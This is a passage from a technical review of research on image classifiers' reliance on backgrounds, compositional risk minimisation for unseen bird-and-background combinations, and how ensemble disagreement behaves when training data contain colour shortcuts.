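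A photograph of a polar bear on grass may also be harder to classify for reasons unrelated to the grass. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, tested this by automatically cutting out each animal and placing it on plain grey. For a large CLIP model, the gap between the groups fell from 15.0 points to 8.5. On this estimate, the background accounts for a little under half of the gap, and the rest comes from how the animals themselves look. For instance, a flamingo photographed against the sky is usually flying, while one in water is usually standing.

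Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, attribute even less to the background. They hid parts of each picture from a CLIP model to find out which regions supported its answer. The model got 32.1 percent of the easy group and 46.6 percent of the hard group wrong, but they traced nearly the same share of errors to the background in both groups (6.2 and 7.3 percent). In most errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

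This method probably undercounts the background's influence because it assigns each error to one region. When a classifier gives two similar animals nearly equal scores, a small contribution from the background can determine the answer, even though most of the evidence comes from the animal.

Classifiers lose a similar amount of accuracy on vehicles. Kattakinda and Feizi (2022) built *FOCUS*, a set of about 21,000 photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, by using a search engine to find pictures such as "ship on grass". The accuracy of eight models fell by 15 to 20 points when the location was uncommon for the object. ResNet-50 labelled an aeroplane on water "seashore", which counts as an error in the benchmark although it correctly describes the picture. As in CounterAnimal, the common and uncommon settings use different photographs, so part of the loss may come from differences in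 the objects' size or pose.

### Pasting an object onto another background

To change only the background, researchers cut an object out of one photograph and paste it into another, a method called compositing. This avoids the problem of flying flamingos, but the pasted edges, lighting and scale may confuse a classifier whatever the background shows.

In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues separated the effect of the background from the effect of pasting. They sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect, and made two test sets by pasting objects onto new backgrounds. In one set, each background came from another picture of the object's own class, and in the other, from a picture of a random class. Because both sets contain pasted objects, the difference in a classifier's accuracy between them should reflect what the background shows.

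The least accurate of five ImageNet models recognised 91.0 percent of the original pictures, 69.7 percent of objects on another background from their own class and 56.1 percent of objects on random backgrounds. With the second figure as the control, the loss from unsuitable backgrounds was 13.6 points, compared with 35 points if measured from the originals. For the other four models, the controlled loss was between 6 and 12 points. Xiao and colleagues also searched for the worst background for each object and found that 87.5 percent of objects had at least one that made a model name the background's class instead.

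Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, varied the degree of mismatch between object and background. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled in the holes and inserted objects from other classes. They defined the distance between object and background by how differently ten trained classifiers represent the inserted object's class and the original object's class. In 35 models, accuracy fell steadily as this distance grew, by 9 to 19 points from the nearest pairs to the furthest. The decline remained after they allowed for the object's size and position and for visible edges. For a minority of backgrounds, more often those with man-made surroundings, accuracy rose with distance.

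Bersch and colleagues examined the internals of one model and found that in some failures, many patches of the picture still indicated the right object even though the final answer was wrong. A correction that used this evidence raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the pictures they had used to design it. But in most of the additional failures at greater distances, few patches indicated the object.

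### The hardest pairing

In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) asks whether a set of bad backgrounds is bad for classifiers in general or only for the ones used to find it. Li took eight kinds of object and eight kinds of background from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which people have outlined each object. For each of the 64 combinations, Li pasted 100 objects, all at the same size, onto 100 backgrounds. A classifier chose among the eight object labels, so "seashore" was not a possible answer.

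A *pairing* gives each object a different background, which allows 40,320 pairings. Li split 40 ImageNet classifiers into two halves of similar accuracy. Li used one half to score all 64 combinations and chose the pairing with the lowest total score as the hardest. Li then tested the other half on that pairing and on 200 random ones. Every pairing used the same objects and backgrounds, so only the matching differed.

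To check whether pasting itself affected the classifiers, Li also cut out each object and pasted it back onto its own surroundings. Li excluded a classifier from the main comparison if its number of correct answers out of 800 differed from its number on the original pictures by more than 8. Because this check compares only totals, a classifier could pass despite new errors on some pictures if new correct answers on others offset them.

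On the original photographs, the hardest pairing reduced the second half's mean accuracy from 49.8 to 42.4 percent. This overstates the drop, because the same photographs were used to find the worst of 40,320 pairings. After allowing for the search, Li could be confident only that the drop was at least 1.3 points, which is below the 3-point minimum set in advance for a drop to count.

The better evidence comes from 1,600 new photographs. On these, the 14 classifiers that passed the pasting check averaged 50.3 percent on random pairings and 43.7 percent on the hardest pairing, a drop of 6.6 points with a lower bound of 4.2. The drop was 7.1 points on a third set of photographs, and blurring the pasted edges made little difference.

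All 14 classifiers lost accuracy, and the weaker ones generally lost more. VGG-16, an older network, lost 11.5 points, while the most accurate classifier lost 4.6. The members of an ensemble built from such different designs would therefore tend to do worse on the same combinations. Their disagreement might still give a useful warning, because classifiers that fail on the same picture can give different wrong answers. Li measured only accuracy, which doesn't show how often their wrong answers differed.

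The average hides large differences between objects. In the table below, the third column compares each combination with the same objects on plain grey, using the half of the classifiers that chose the pairing. The fourth shows the change from random pairings for the held-out classifiers on the new photographs. The last shows how often COCO photographs of the object contain that background.

| Object | Background in hardest pairing | Change from grey (points) | Change from random pairings (points) | Share of COCO photographs |
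|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | building | −51.3 | −22.9 | 37% |
| Truck | sea | −21.4 | −13.9 | 2% |
| Bus | concrete wall | −16.0 | −6.9 | 19% |
| Cat | grass | −23.9 | −6.4 | 5% |
| Horse | snow | −10.7 | −2.6 | 3% |
| Dog | sky | −0.4 | −1.3 | 18% |
| Train | tree | −3.3 | −0.2 | 60% |
| Car | clouds | −12.1 | +1.8 | 16% |

Aeroplanes lost 51 points on buildings but only 4 on clouds. Dogs lost at most 2 points on any of the eight backgrounds. The search paired cars with clouds, even though cars did slightly better there than on their average background, because it minimised the total and could use each background only once.

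Aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea account for about 70 percent of the drop in the fourth column. When Li removed those two objects and two backgrounds, the drop for the hardest remaining pairing was 3.0 points on the new photographs, with a lower bound of 0.6. This suggests that the remaining effect is real but small.

Part of the contrast between dogs and aeroplanes comes from the scoring. ImageNet has 118 classes that count as "dog" in this test and one that counts as "aeroplane", and Li adds up the probabilities within each label. A classifier that spread its probability evenly over all 1,000 classes would therefore output "dog" every time. This favours dogs over aeroplanes whenever a classifier is uncertain. The scoring can't be the whole explanation, since trains also have only one class and lost at most 4 points on any background.

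### Rare, absent or just difficult

These results may not show how classifiers handle missing combinations, because the evidence that the difficult pairs were absent from training is poor. Buildings appear in 37 percent of COCO's aeroplane photographs, yet no background caused a larger drop for aeroplanes. Snow appears in 1 percent of them and caused a 30-point drop. For cars, the rarest background was the least harmful. The sea appears in 2 percent of car photographs and caused a 9-point drop, while concrete walls appear in 22 percent and caused a 21-point drop.

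These shares are only a rough guide to the classifiers' training data. They come from COCO, while the classifiers were trained on ImageNet and in some cases on other datasets too. The shares also count a background anywhere in the picture, so an airport terminal at the edge of a photograph counts as a building even if the aeroplane is in front of the sky. The training data could therefore include many aeroplanes near buildings but few directly in front of them.

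The visual texture of a background may matter as much as its familiarity. Most objects lost little against sky and clouds. Even cats lost only 6 points against sky and 8 against clouds, although they hardly ever appear with either in COCO. Plain backgrounds may make an object's outline easier to see. But texture doesn't explain why aeroplanes lost 27 points and cars 21 against concrete walls, while cats lost only 2. Familiarity would explain that difference, because cats are the objects that appear most often with such walls in COCO.

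Kattakinda and Feizi distinguish two reasons why a pair might be unusual. Ships on grass are rare in the world, so any large collection will contain few of them. Aeroplanes on water are not especially rare, because seaplanes exist, but ImageNet's aeroplane classes are airliners and warplanes, so the choice of labels may have left the pair out almost entirely. To find out what ImageNet contains, they trained a classifier to label the location in each photograph. It agreed with people about 75 percent of the time. That is accurate enough to estimate how common snow is overall, but not to show that a particular animal never appears on snow, because even a small error rate would produce false sightings or hide the few real ones.

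However, the training data causes part of the dependence on backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues trained one model on ordinary pictures and another on pictures whose backgrounds came from random classes. The second was 17.3 points more accurate on random backgrounds. Some of that gain could come from training on pasted pictures, but that alone would not explain why the second model's accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across five test sets with matching, mismatched and missing backgrounds. The second model was less accurate than the first on the original photographs, where the background is a helpful clue.

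There is strong evidence that classifiers depend on background, but the size of the effect in natural photographs is uncertain. Changing only the background behind the same objects lowers accuracy, even for classifiers and photographs that were not used to choose the background. In Li's test, two combinations accounted for most of the loss, so the average is a poor guide to how a new combination would fare. The training sets were too large and too loosely labelled for anyone to list their combinations, so a failure may reflect a rare combination, an absent one or a cluttered picture, and each of these needs a different remedy.

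To separate these explanations, a researcher has to control which combinations go into training. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) does this with CounterAnimal's photographs. It pairs similar animals, such as the ptarmigan and the prairie chicken, and gives each animal a single background in the training set. The test set includes photographs of each animal against the other's background. These combinations are left out of that training set by design, although they may have appeared in the other pictures used earlier to train the underlying network.

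## Bird photographs with one combination removed

The surest way to know that a combination is missing from a training set is to delete it. Waterbirds, a collection of composite photographs, suits such an experiment because it has only two factors with two values each. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by cutting birds out of existing photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, "waterbird" and every other species "landbird". The water backgrounds are oceans and lakes, and the land backgrounds are forests. In the 4,795 training photographs, 95 percent of each kind of bird appear on the matching background, which gives roughly these numbers:

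| | Water | Land |
|---|---|---|
| **Waterbird** | 1,060 | 56 |
| **Landbird** | 180 | 3,500 |

In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. Researchers usually report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the combination where the classifier does worst. A network that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the ordinary way got 97.0 percent right on average (weighting the combinations by their training frequencies) but only 63.7 percent on its worst combination.

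All four combinations are present there, though one is rare. To test the effect of a missing combination, Mahajan and colleagues deleted one from the training photographs and from the validation photographs they used to choose training settings. They kept all four combinations in the test set, and repeated the experiment with each combination deleted in turn. Here too, the pictures used earlier to train the underlying network may have included the deleted combination.

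### Rare combinations and empty ones

Suppose we delete the waterbirds on land and train a classifier to output a probability for each combination of bird and background. Bayes' rule gives the probabilities it should learn:

P(combination | photograph) = P(photograph | combination) × P(combination) / P(photograph).

P(combination) is the combination's share of the training set. This share is now zero for waterbirds on land, so the best-fitting classifier gives that combination zero probability for every photograph.

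A classifier that predicts only the type of bird has the same problem. Its probability for "waterbird" is the sum of the probabilities for waterbird on land and waterbird on water. The first is zero, and the second is close to zero if the background is clearly a forest, so the classifier predicts "landbird" with near certainty. That prediction is correct for the data source it was trained on, where no waterbird appears on land.

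The standard remedy for rare combinations is to give them more weight in training. The simplest method, upweighting, gives every combination the same total weight. The 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2 percent of the full training set, so each of them then counts about 21 times as much as before. Sagawa and colleagues' own method, group distributionally robust optimisation or *GroupDRO*, adjusts the weights during training. It looks for the network that minimises

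max over combinations *g* of (average loss on the photographs of *g*),

where the loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels. The procedure keeps one weight per combination and raises it when the loss on that combination is high. It then rescales the weights to sum to one, and scales each training step by the weight of the combination in the photograph.

Upweighting and GroupDRO can fail when a large network memorises the photographs. Once it fits all of them, including the 56, every loss is close to zero and reweighting the losses has almost no effect. Sagawa and colleagues therefore used stronger penalties on large network weights, or stopped training early. With tuned settings, worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7 percent to 88.0 percent with upweighting and 91.4 percent with GroupDRO.

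But neither method can raise the weight of a combination with no photographs, because there is no loss to multiply. GroupDRO takes its maximum only over the combinations in the training data. One variant adds *C*/√*n* to the loss of a combination with *n* photographs, to allow for overfitting on small groups. For *n* = 0 this term is infinite, but it doesn't help because it is the same for every network and so doesn't favour one network over another.

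### Adding and subtracting combinations

To predict anything about a combination with no training examples, a method needs an assumption that connects that combination to the others. Mahajan and colleagues' method, compositional risk minimisation (*CRM*), assumes that each factor contributes separately. Under this assumption, simple arithmetic determines which missing combinations can be inferred from the data.

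The arithmetic uses *one-hot vectors*. Each factor gets one position per value, with a 1 at the value that is present and 0 elsewhere, and a combination is the list of these digits for all its factors. For Waterbirds, the three combinations that remain after the deletion add up to the fourth:

| Weight | Combination | Waterbird | Landbird | Water | Land |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | Landbird on land | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
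| −1 | Landbird on water | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| +1 | Waterbird on water | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total: 1** | **Waterbird on land** | **1** | **0** | **0** | **1** |

An affine combination is a weighted sum whose weights add up to 1 and may be negative. The *discrete affine hull* of a training set is the set of all factor combinations whose one-hot vectors are affine combinations of those in training. It is "discrete" because it excludes most weighted sums, such as half of one vector plus half of another, which do not describe any combination of values. In Waterbirds, the hull of any three combinations contains all four. The additive model trained on three combinations relied on the same sum to score the fourth, a camel on grass, correctly.

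No such sum exists for the original cows and camels. If the positions stand for cow, camel, grass and desert, in that order, then a cow on grass is (1, 0, 1, 0) and a camel in a desert is (0, 1, 0, 1). With weights *α* and 1 − *α*, their sum is (*α*, 1 − *α*, *α*, 1 − *α*). A cow in a desert is (1, 0, 0, 1), which would require *α* to be 1 in the first position and 0 in the third. The hull therefore contains only the two combinations already seen.

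### A graph of values seen together

With two factors, a graph can replace the arithmetic for checking whether a missing combination lies in the hull. Each animal and each background is a point, and a line joins an animal to a background whenever the training set shows them together. A missing combination lies in the hull exactly when a path of lines connects its animal to its background. Mahajan and colleagues prove an equivalent rule on a graph whose points are whole combinations, and they credit Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma with an earlier result on graphs of values.

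Take three animals, three backgrounds and four training combinations:

| | Grass | Desert | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cow** | seen | seen | undetermined |
| **Camel** | filled in | seen | undetermined |
| **Penguin** | undetermined | undetermined | seen |

The lines join cow, camel, grass and desert into one connected group, and penguin and snow into another. A path leads from camel to desert to cow to grass, so a camel on grass lies in the hull. Its weights along the path are +1 for camel in desert, −1 for cow in desert and +1 for cow on grass. No path leads from cow to snow, or from penguin to grass or desert.

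An additive model shows why the separate pieces matter. If the penguin's contribution rises by 5 and that of snow falls by 5, the score for a penguin on snow stays the same. The other three training combinations involve neither value, so the model fits the data as well as before. But the score for a penguin on grass rises by 5, and the score for a cow on snow falls by 5. The same is true for any number in place of 5, so the training data doesn't determine these two scores at all.

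Suppose we can collect one more combination. Adding a camel on snow joins the two pieces and determines all nine cells. A penguin on grass, for example, is penguin on snow, minus camel on snow, plus camel in desert, minus cow in desert, plus cow on grass. Adding a camel on grass instead leaves four cells undetermined, because the additive model could already work out that combination. *Coverage*, the share of all combinations that appear in training, is five ninths in both cases.

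If the additive assumption holds, the graph shows, before anyone trains a model, which cells have remaining epistemic uncertainty. It doesn't show how a network will behave in those cells, and the network may still make confident predictions there.

With three or more factors, a chain of shared values is not enough to show that an unseen combination lies in the hull. If the only photographs show a cow on grass by day and a camel in a desert by day, the two combinations share the value "day", but animal and background are still confounded, so a cow in a desert by day lies outside the hull. One therefore has to check the vectors directly.

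### Additive energies

A photograph is not a score, so CRM needs an additive assumption that suits images. It uses *energies*, functions that assign a low number to photographs that fit a description and a high number to those that don't. There is one energy for each value of each factor. For a photograph *x*, the assumption is

p(*x* | bird, background) = exp(−*E*_bird(*x*) − *E*_background(*x*)) / *Z*(bird, background),

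where *Z* is the constant that makes the total probability of all photographs equal to one. The exponential turns the sum into a product, so a photograph is likely only if both energies are low. It has to look like a waterbird and also like a land scene.

Mahajan and colleagues contrast this assumption with earlier theories in which the image itself is a sum of parts, such as a picture of a bird plus a picture of a background. Energies are more flexible because each one can be any function of the whole photograph, and the same combination of bird and background can produce many different photographs. But the assumption excludes any energy term that depends on the bird and the background jointly.

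Under this assumption, the weights +1, −1 and +1 apply to the logarithms of the probabilities. Undoing the logarithms gives

p(*x* | waterbird, land) ∝ p(*x* | landbird, land) × p(*x* | waterbird, water) / p(*x* | landbird, water).

Every term on the right concerns a combination seen in training, and the proof relies on this. If a learned model of this form matches the true distribution on the three seen combinations, its total energy for each can differ from the true energy only by a constant that doesn't depend on the photograph. In the weighted sum these constants combine into one, so the energy for the fourth combination is also correct up to a constant, which is removed by requiring the probabilities to total one. Mahajan and colleagues also prove that for a combination outside the hull, some models fit every training combination perfectly and still get the distribution wrong.

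They illustrate the method with four clouds of points on a plane. Each is a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 in both directions, and the clouds are centred at (1, 1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1). Let the horizontal coordinate be −1 for waterbirds and +1 for landbirds, and the vertical coordinate −1 for land and +1 for water. Training shows the first three clouds equally often and never the fourth, the waterbirds on land. Multiplying and dividing the three Gaussian densities as in the formula above gives another Gaussian, with its centre at

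(1, −1) + (−1, 1) − (1, 1) = (−1, −1),

which is where the missing cloud lies. At that centre, the ideal classifier for the three training clouds and the ideal classifier for all four give these probabilities:

| Combination | Trained on three clouds | Adjusted to four clouds |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on water | 6% | 1% |
| Waterbird on water | 47% | 10% |
| Landbird on land | 47% | 10% |
| Waterbird on land | 0% | 78% |

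The first classifier gives the most typical waterbird on land a total probability of 53 percent of being a landbird, so it gets that bird wrong, and it correctly classifies fewer than half of the birds in the waterbird-on-land cloud. The second gives "waterbird" 88 percent for the same bird. Both use the same three clouds of data, and the second does better because of the additive assumption and the expectation that the fourth cloud will appear.

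### Training first, adjusting afterwards

Estimating the full distribution of photographs is very hard, mainly because *Z* involves a sum over every possible image. CRM avoids this by training a classifier. The first step trains a network to output one energy for each factor value, here four numbers. It scores a seen combination *z* as

−*E*(*x*, *z*) + log p(*z*) − *B*(*z*),

where *E*(*x*, *z*) is the sum of the two energies, p(*z*) is the combination's share of the training set and *B*(*z*) is a learned offset that stands in for log *Z*. The usual formula, softmax, turns the scores into probabilities, and training adjusts the network until these match the labelled combinations.

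The network now has energies for "waterbird" and "land", but no offset for the two together, because no photograph taught it one. In the second step, CRM calculates the missing offset from the training photographs:

*B*\*(*z*) = log of the average over *x* of [exp(−*E*(*x*, *z*)) / Σ exp(−*E*(*x*, *z*′) + log p(*z*′) − *B*(*z*′))].

The sum over the seen combinations *z*′ is large for photographs of a common kind and small for those of a rare kind. Dividing by it corrects for averaging over only the training photographs, while *Z* covers all possible ones. Statisticians call this importance sampling. CRM recalculates the offsets of all four combinations this way and replaces the training shares with equal shares of one quarter. To classify the bird, it adds the probabilities for each type of bird across the two backgrounds.

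Mahajan and colleagues prove that the result is the best possible classifier for the new mixture if the energies are additive and the missing combination lies in the hull. The proof also requires the first-step classifier to give the right odds among the seen combinations for every possible photograph, including those of waterbirds on land. Unlimited training data would ensure this, because the theory assumes that any photograph has at least a tiny probability under each seen combination. But with fewer than 5,000 photographs, the network has to extrapolate.

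Wang, Si and colleagues (2024) give a similar warning about their own method in *Enhancing Compositional Generalization via Compositional Feature Alignment*. They train one output layer for the class and another for the setting, force the two to use perpendicular directions in the network's internal features, and then fine-tune the network to fit these layers. Even if the features of all training images separate perfectly in this way, those of an unseen combination may not.

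### Accuracy after a deletion

How well CRM copes with these difficulties has to be measured. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent on four datasets, averaged over the possible deletions, with the figure for no deletion in brackets. (NICO++ lacks some combinations from the start, so it had no further deletions from training.)

| Dataset | Ordinary training | GroupDRO | Logit adjustment | CRM |
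|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 43.0 (62.3) | 42.3 (87.3) | 77.3 (89.7) | 78.7 (86.0) |
| CelebA | 39.0 (52.0) | 67.8 (91.0) | 57.4 (86.7) | 81.8 (89.0) |
| MultiNLI | 7.5 (68.0) | 34.3 (57.0) | 55.0 (71.7) | 58.7 (74.7) |
| NICO++ | 35.3 (35.3) | 36.7 (33.7) | 33.0 (35.3) | 40.3 (39.0) |

GroupDRO matches CRM on the complete Waterbirds data, but removing a combination lowers GroupDRO's score by 45 points and CRM's by only 7. *Logit adjustment* methods correct a classifier's scores for how often each label occurs with each background. On Waterbirds, the version in the table comes within 1.4 points of CRM, no more than the variation between training runs. The experiment is therefore good evidence against GroupDRO when a combination has no training examples, but evidence that CRM outperforms logit adjustment has to come from other datasets.

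CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits in which the label is blond or non-blond hair and the second factor is gender. CRM leads logit adjustment by 24 points on this dataset. Mahajan and colleagues also ran a version with three more factors (glasses, hats and earrings), for 32 combinations in total. On that version, CRM reached 63.2 percent, compared with 34.3 for the next best method, 11.2 for GroupDRO and 0.9 for ordinary training.

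The averages conceal large differences between the deletions. These are the worst-group accuracies for Waterbirds:

| Deleted combination | Ordinary training | GroupDRO | CRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 67.0 | 59.7 | 83.0 |
| Landbird on water | 28.0 | 11.7 | 73.0 |
| Waterbird on land | 38.3 | 67.0 | 83.7 |
| Waterbird on water | 38.7 | 31.0 | 75.0 |

GroupDRO helped considerably when waterbirds on land were deleted. The landbirds on water are then the only photographs whose background does not match the bird, and GroupDRO can give them more weight, which probably discourages the network from using the background. When landbirds on water were deleted, the only mismatched photographs were the 56 waterbirds on land, and GroupDRO did worse than ordinary training. Reweighting affects an empty combination only through the other combinations, and it can help or hurt. Logit adjustment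 scored 78.7 with landbirds on water deleted, somewhat above CRM, but the two results varied too much between runs to rank the methods.

The zero probability from Bayes' rule is clearest in MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The classifier has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The second factor is the presence of negation words such as "never", which are common in contradictions. When Mahajan and colleagues deleted the pairs where the second sentence follows from the first and contains no negation, ordinary training got 0.0 percent of its worst group right, and CRM got 50.0 percent. CRM's lowest result for any deletion was 31.0 percent.

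NICO++ is the least convincing case. It has 60 object classes in 6 settings, and 337 of the 360 combinations appear in training. CRM's gain of 5 points over ordinary training is within the noise, since its standard error alone is 4.3. The measure is a more likely cause than the gaps in the data. The test set has about 49 photographs per combination, so one photograph changes a group's accuracy by about 2 points, and the result depends on the lowest of 360 such figures. The worst group may well be a hard one that was present in training. If every class and setting appears somewhere in training, splitting the graph of classes and settings into two pieces would take at least 64 missing combinations. Only 23 are missing, so all 360 lie in the hull.

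To test whether the calculated offset matters, Mahajan and colleagues kept the same trained network and equal shares but used the offsets from the first step, which contain no information about the missing combination. Worst-group accuracy fell from 78.7 to 55.7 percent on Waterbirds, and it also fell on the other five datasets. Most of CRM's gain over ordinary training therefore depends on the second step. The equal shares also matter, especially on CelebA. When the researchers instead used the true frequencies of the combinations in the test set, CRM's average accuracy rose from 91.1 to 94.3 percent, but its worst-group accuracy fell from 81.8 to 34.1 percent. Using equal shares therefore leads to more errors on common combinations but fewer on rare ones.

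### How many combinations are enough

A table with two factors of *d* values each has *d*² combinations, but 2*d* − 1 well-chosen ones determine the rest. One full row and one full column are enough, because they connect every value to every other. For *m* factors, the minimum is *m*(*d* − 1) + 1. With ten values per factor, the minimum is 19 of 100 combinations for two factors and 46 of 100,000 for five.

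Few datasets come from such careful planning, so Mahajan and colleagues ask what happens if the training combinations are a random draw. They prove that

2*c*(*md* + *d* log *d*)

draws put every combination in the hull with a probability of at least 1 − 1/*c*, provided *d* is large enough. For a 90 percent guarantee, *c* is 10. With five factors of ten values, the formula gives

2 × 10 × (5 × 10 + 10 × 2.30) ≈ 1,460,

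or 1.5 percent of the 100,000 combinations. A slightly different form in the paper's appendix gives about 1,660. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of factors, while the requirement grows only in proportion to it.

For two factors of ten values, the same formula gives about 860 draws from a table of 100 combinations. Draws can repeat, but a sample that large would almost certainly contain all 100 combinations, leaving none to fill in. The bound is loose because the proof estimates the average number of draws needed and then multiplies it by *c*. A direct calculation with the graph shows that about 50 draws, covering some 40 different combinations, give a roughly 90 percent chance of connecting all the values.

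Assuming random draws is also optimistic. Real gaps tend to follow a pattern, because of where animals live and where photographers go. For example, a training set might have ten animals and ten backgrounds, with five animals from cold regions appearing on all five cold backgrounds and the other five on all five hot ones. It covers 50 of the 100 combinations, and the hull contains no others. The 19 combinations that fill one row and one column would have been enough to determine the whole table.

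The right data are not sufficient either, as an experiment in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* shows. Networks learned to draw pictures of two simple shapes from a description of each one's position, size, shape and colour. In training, one of the two shapes always stayed in a fixed starting form while the other varied, which amounts to one row and one column of the table. An ordinary network explained 95 percent of the variation in pictures like the training ones, but on the full range of pairs it did worse than always guessing the average picture. A network that drew each shape separately and then overlaid them, as the true process did, still explained 95 percent. (Network experiments on coverage, without this built-in knowledge, have their own results.)

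That paper also shows that which combinations the training data needs depends on how the parts combine. If the two shapes were always close together, one would hide much of the other, and the network could not learn what the hidden part looks like. Each part of the rear shape must be visible in at least one training picture.

### Labels and exceptions

CRM needs a label for every factor of every training photograph. Somebody has to record, for example, that a duck stands in front of a forest, which takes work and requires knowing beforehand that backgrounds matter. Mahajan and colleagues name this as a key limitation, and it also applies to the methods of Wang, Sagawa and their colleagues. Approximate labels may be good enough for some purposes. In a CelebA experiment with all combinations present, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with one for whether the person wore lipstick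 and added four irrelevant attributes. GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7 to 78.9 percent, still well above the 37.8 percent reached by ordinary training. CRM may tolerate approximate labels less well, because it uses labels to build the missing combination, while GroupDRO uses them only to set weights.

The additive assumption is harder to deal with. Waterbirds probably satisfies it better than most data, since the researchers pasted each bird onto its background, so the bird's posture could not depend on the background. In natural photographs posture can depend on the background, as it does for flamingos, and adding an energy for "flamingo" to one for "sky" cannot fully capture that dependence. CRM also does well on CelebA, whose portraits are not composites, so its success doesn't depend on pasting. But hair colour and gender might interact less than an animal and its surroundings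 do.

One response is to allow some interaction but restrict its form. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) does this for models that predict a number. It notes that purely additive models extend easily to new combinations but permit no interactions. It therefore adds a limited set of interaction terms, with conditions on how these may rise and fall. This lets a model handle more cases, but it replaces one assumption about unseen combinations with another.

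An engineer can use the training data to test additivity only if they contain more combinations than the minimum needed for a prediction. The problem solved by hand had three of four combinations, all of which were needed to predict the fourth, so none were left for a check. With a larger table, the engineer can hide one combination, predict it from the rest and compare the prediction with the real data, as Mahajan and colleagues did with their deletions. A poor prediction would be a good reason to distrust the method on that dataset, but an accurate one is weaker evidence that the method will work for a combination nobody has photographed, since that combination may be missing because it is unusual.

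## Coloured digits: what ordinary ensembles report

Compositional risk minimisation needs a label for every factor, so it cannot help an engineer who doesn't know that backgrounds matter. That engineer might instead train an ordinary ensemble and hope its members disagree about a cow in a desert. Wimmer and colleagues studied how a shortcut in the training data affects this disagreement.

The networks sorted handwritten digits from MNIST into three classes: 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9. The shortcut was colour, with red for 1–3, green for 4–6 and blue for 7–9. Of the 10,000 training images, 50, 95 or 100 percent were coloured and the rest were black and white. A weaker version of the shortcut used a single coloured pixel in the top left corner. Each ensemble had three small convolutional networks, which differed only in their random starting weights and other randomness in training.

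When every training image is coloured, the design looks like this:

| | Red | Green | Blue | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1–3** | training | missing | missing | appendix test |
| **4–6** | missing | training | missing | appendix test |
| **7–9** | missing | missing | training | appendix test |
| **0** | – | – | – | main test |

The main test used white images of the digit 0, which no network had seen in training, so it tested a new factor value rather than a missing combination such as a red 5. Red 5s are missing from every version of the training set, because colouring fewer images adds only white digits.

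A 0 belongs to none of the three classes, so an ideal classifier would be uncertain about it. With colour in 95 or 100 percent of the training images, the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty was close to its maximum and its aleatoric uncertainty close to zero, because each of the three networks confidently chose a different class. Without a shortcut, both kinds of uncertainty varied widely between images, and the networks disagreed completely on only a few.

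The single pixel had a weaker effect. When it appeared in every training image, the networks disagreed at first but agreed more later in training, even though a 0 has no right answer for them to agree on.

Wimmer and colleagues say the conflict over colour affects most test images, but their charts cover only the 20 percent on which the ensemble was least confident. If three networks each picked one of three classes at random, they would pick three different classes for 6 images in 27, or 22 percent. Independent guessing could therefore produce near-maximal disagreement on all the charted images.

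The appendix test used familiar digits without the shortcut. The table gives accuracy at the end of training, where guessing would score 33 percent:

| Training images with the shortcut | Colour | Single pixel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 97% |
| 50% | 95% | 87% |
| 95% | 67% | 67% |
| 100% | 41% | 68% |

When 95 percent of the training images were coloured, about 500 white digits remained, yet accuracy on white digits fell by 30 points. The ensemble's members generally disagreed less than they did on the 0s. But when colour had been a perfect shortcut, they still disagreed strongly on the least-confident images, so in this case disagreement did flag inputs that the ensemble often got wrong.

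An ensemble might report almost no epistemic uncertainty for a red 5. The digit's colour points clearly to the class 1–3, so every network that relies on colour would give the same wrong answer. A white digit contains equal amounts of red, green and blue, so such a network probably gets similar evidence for all three classes, and chance differences in training determine which one it chooses. Wimmer and colleagues did not test digits like the red 5, but they acknowledge that a shortcut need not cause disagreement if all members learn the same one.

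### Ignorance and disagreement

The experiment was meant to inform a dispute about what maximal epistemic uncertainty looks like. Suppose someone is about to toss a coin we know nothing about. On the *ignorance* view, we are most uncertain when every possible bias is equally likely, from a coin that always lands tails to one that always lands heads. On the *disagreement* view, we are most uncertain when we are sure that the coin always lands the same way but don't know which way.

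The entropy decomposition follows the disagreement view. The total uncertainty is 1 bit in both cases, because heads and tails are equally likely overall. If the coin always lands the same way, each hypothesis has zero entropy, so the whole bit is epistemic. If every bias *p* is equally likely, the average entropy is

∫₀¹ H(*p*) d*p* = 1/(2 ln 2) ≈ 0.72 bits,

which leaves only 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty.

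Wimmer and colleagues suggest that both patterns occur, but in different learning situations. When confident hypotheses conflict, at most one can be right, so the others must have learned misleading patterns. Shortcuts should therefore tend to produce disagreement, though Wimmer and colleagues do not claim that shortcuts are the only cause.

For the cow in the desert, the epistemic uncertainty depends on which rules we consider possible. If only the animal rule and the background rule are possible, and equally likely, it is 1 bit. If we also allow rules that label a cow in a desert "cow" any percentage of the time, and treat every percentage as equally likely, it falls to 0.28 bits. The other 0.72 bits then count as label noise, even though the photographs contain no evidence of noise for that combination. An alarm set to go off at half a bit would go off only in the first case.

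### Errors that all members share

Agreement between ensemble members is reassuring only if they could easily have disagreed. Because the members share training data, design and training procedure, they can also share mistakes. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), which introduced the standard method, contains an early example. Its networks were trained on handwritten digits and then tested on letters. They disagreed about letters that looked unlike the digits, but agreed about the letter I and some forms of J, which look like a 1.

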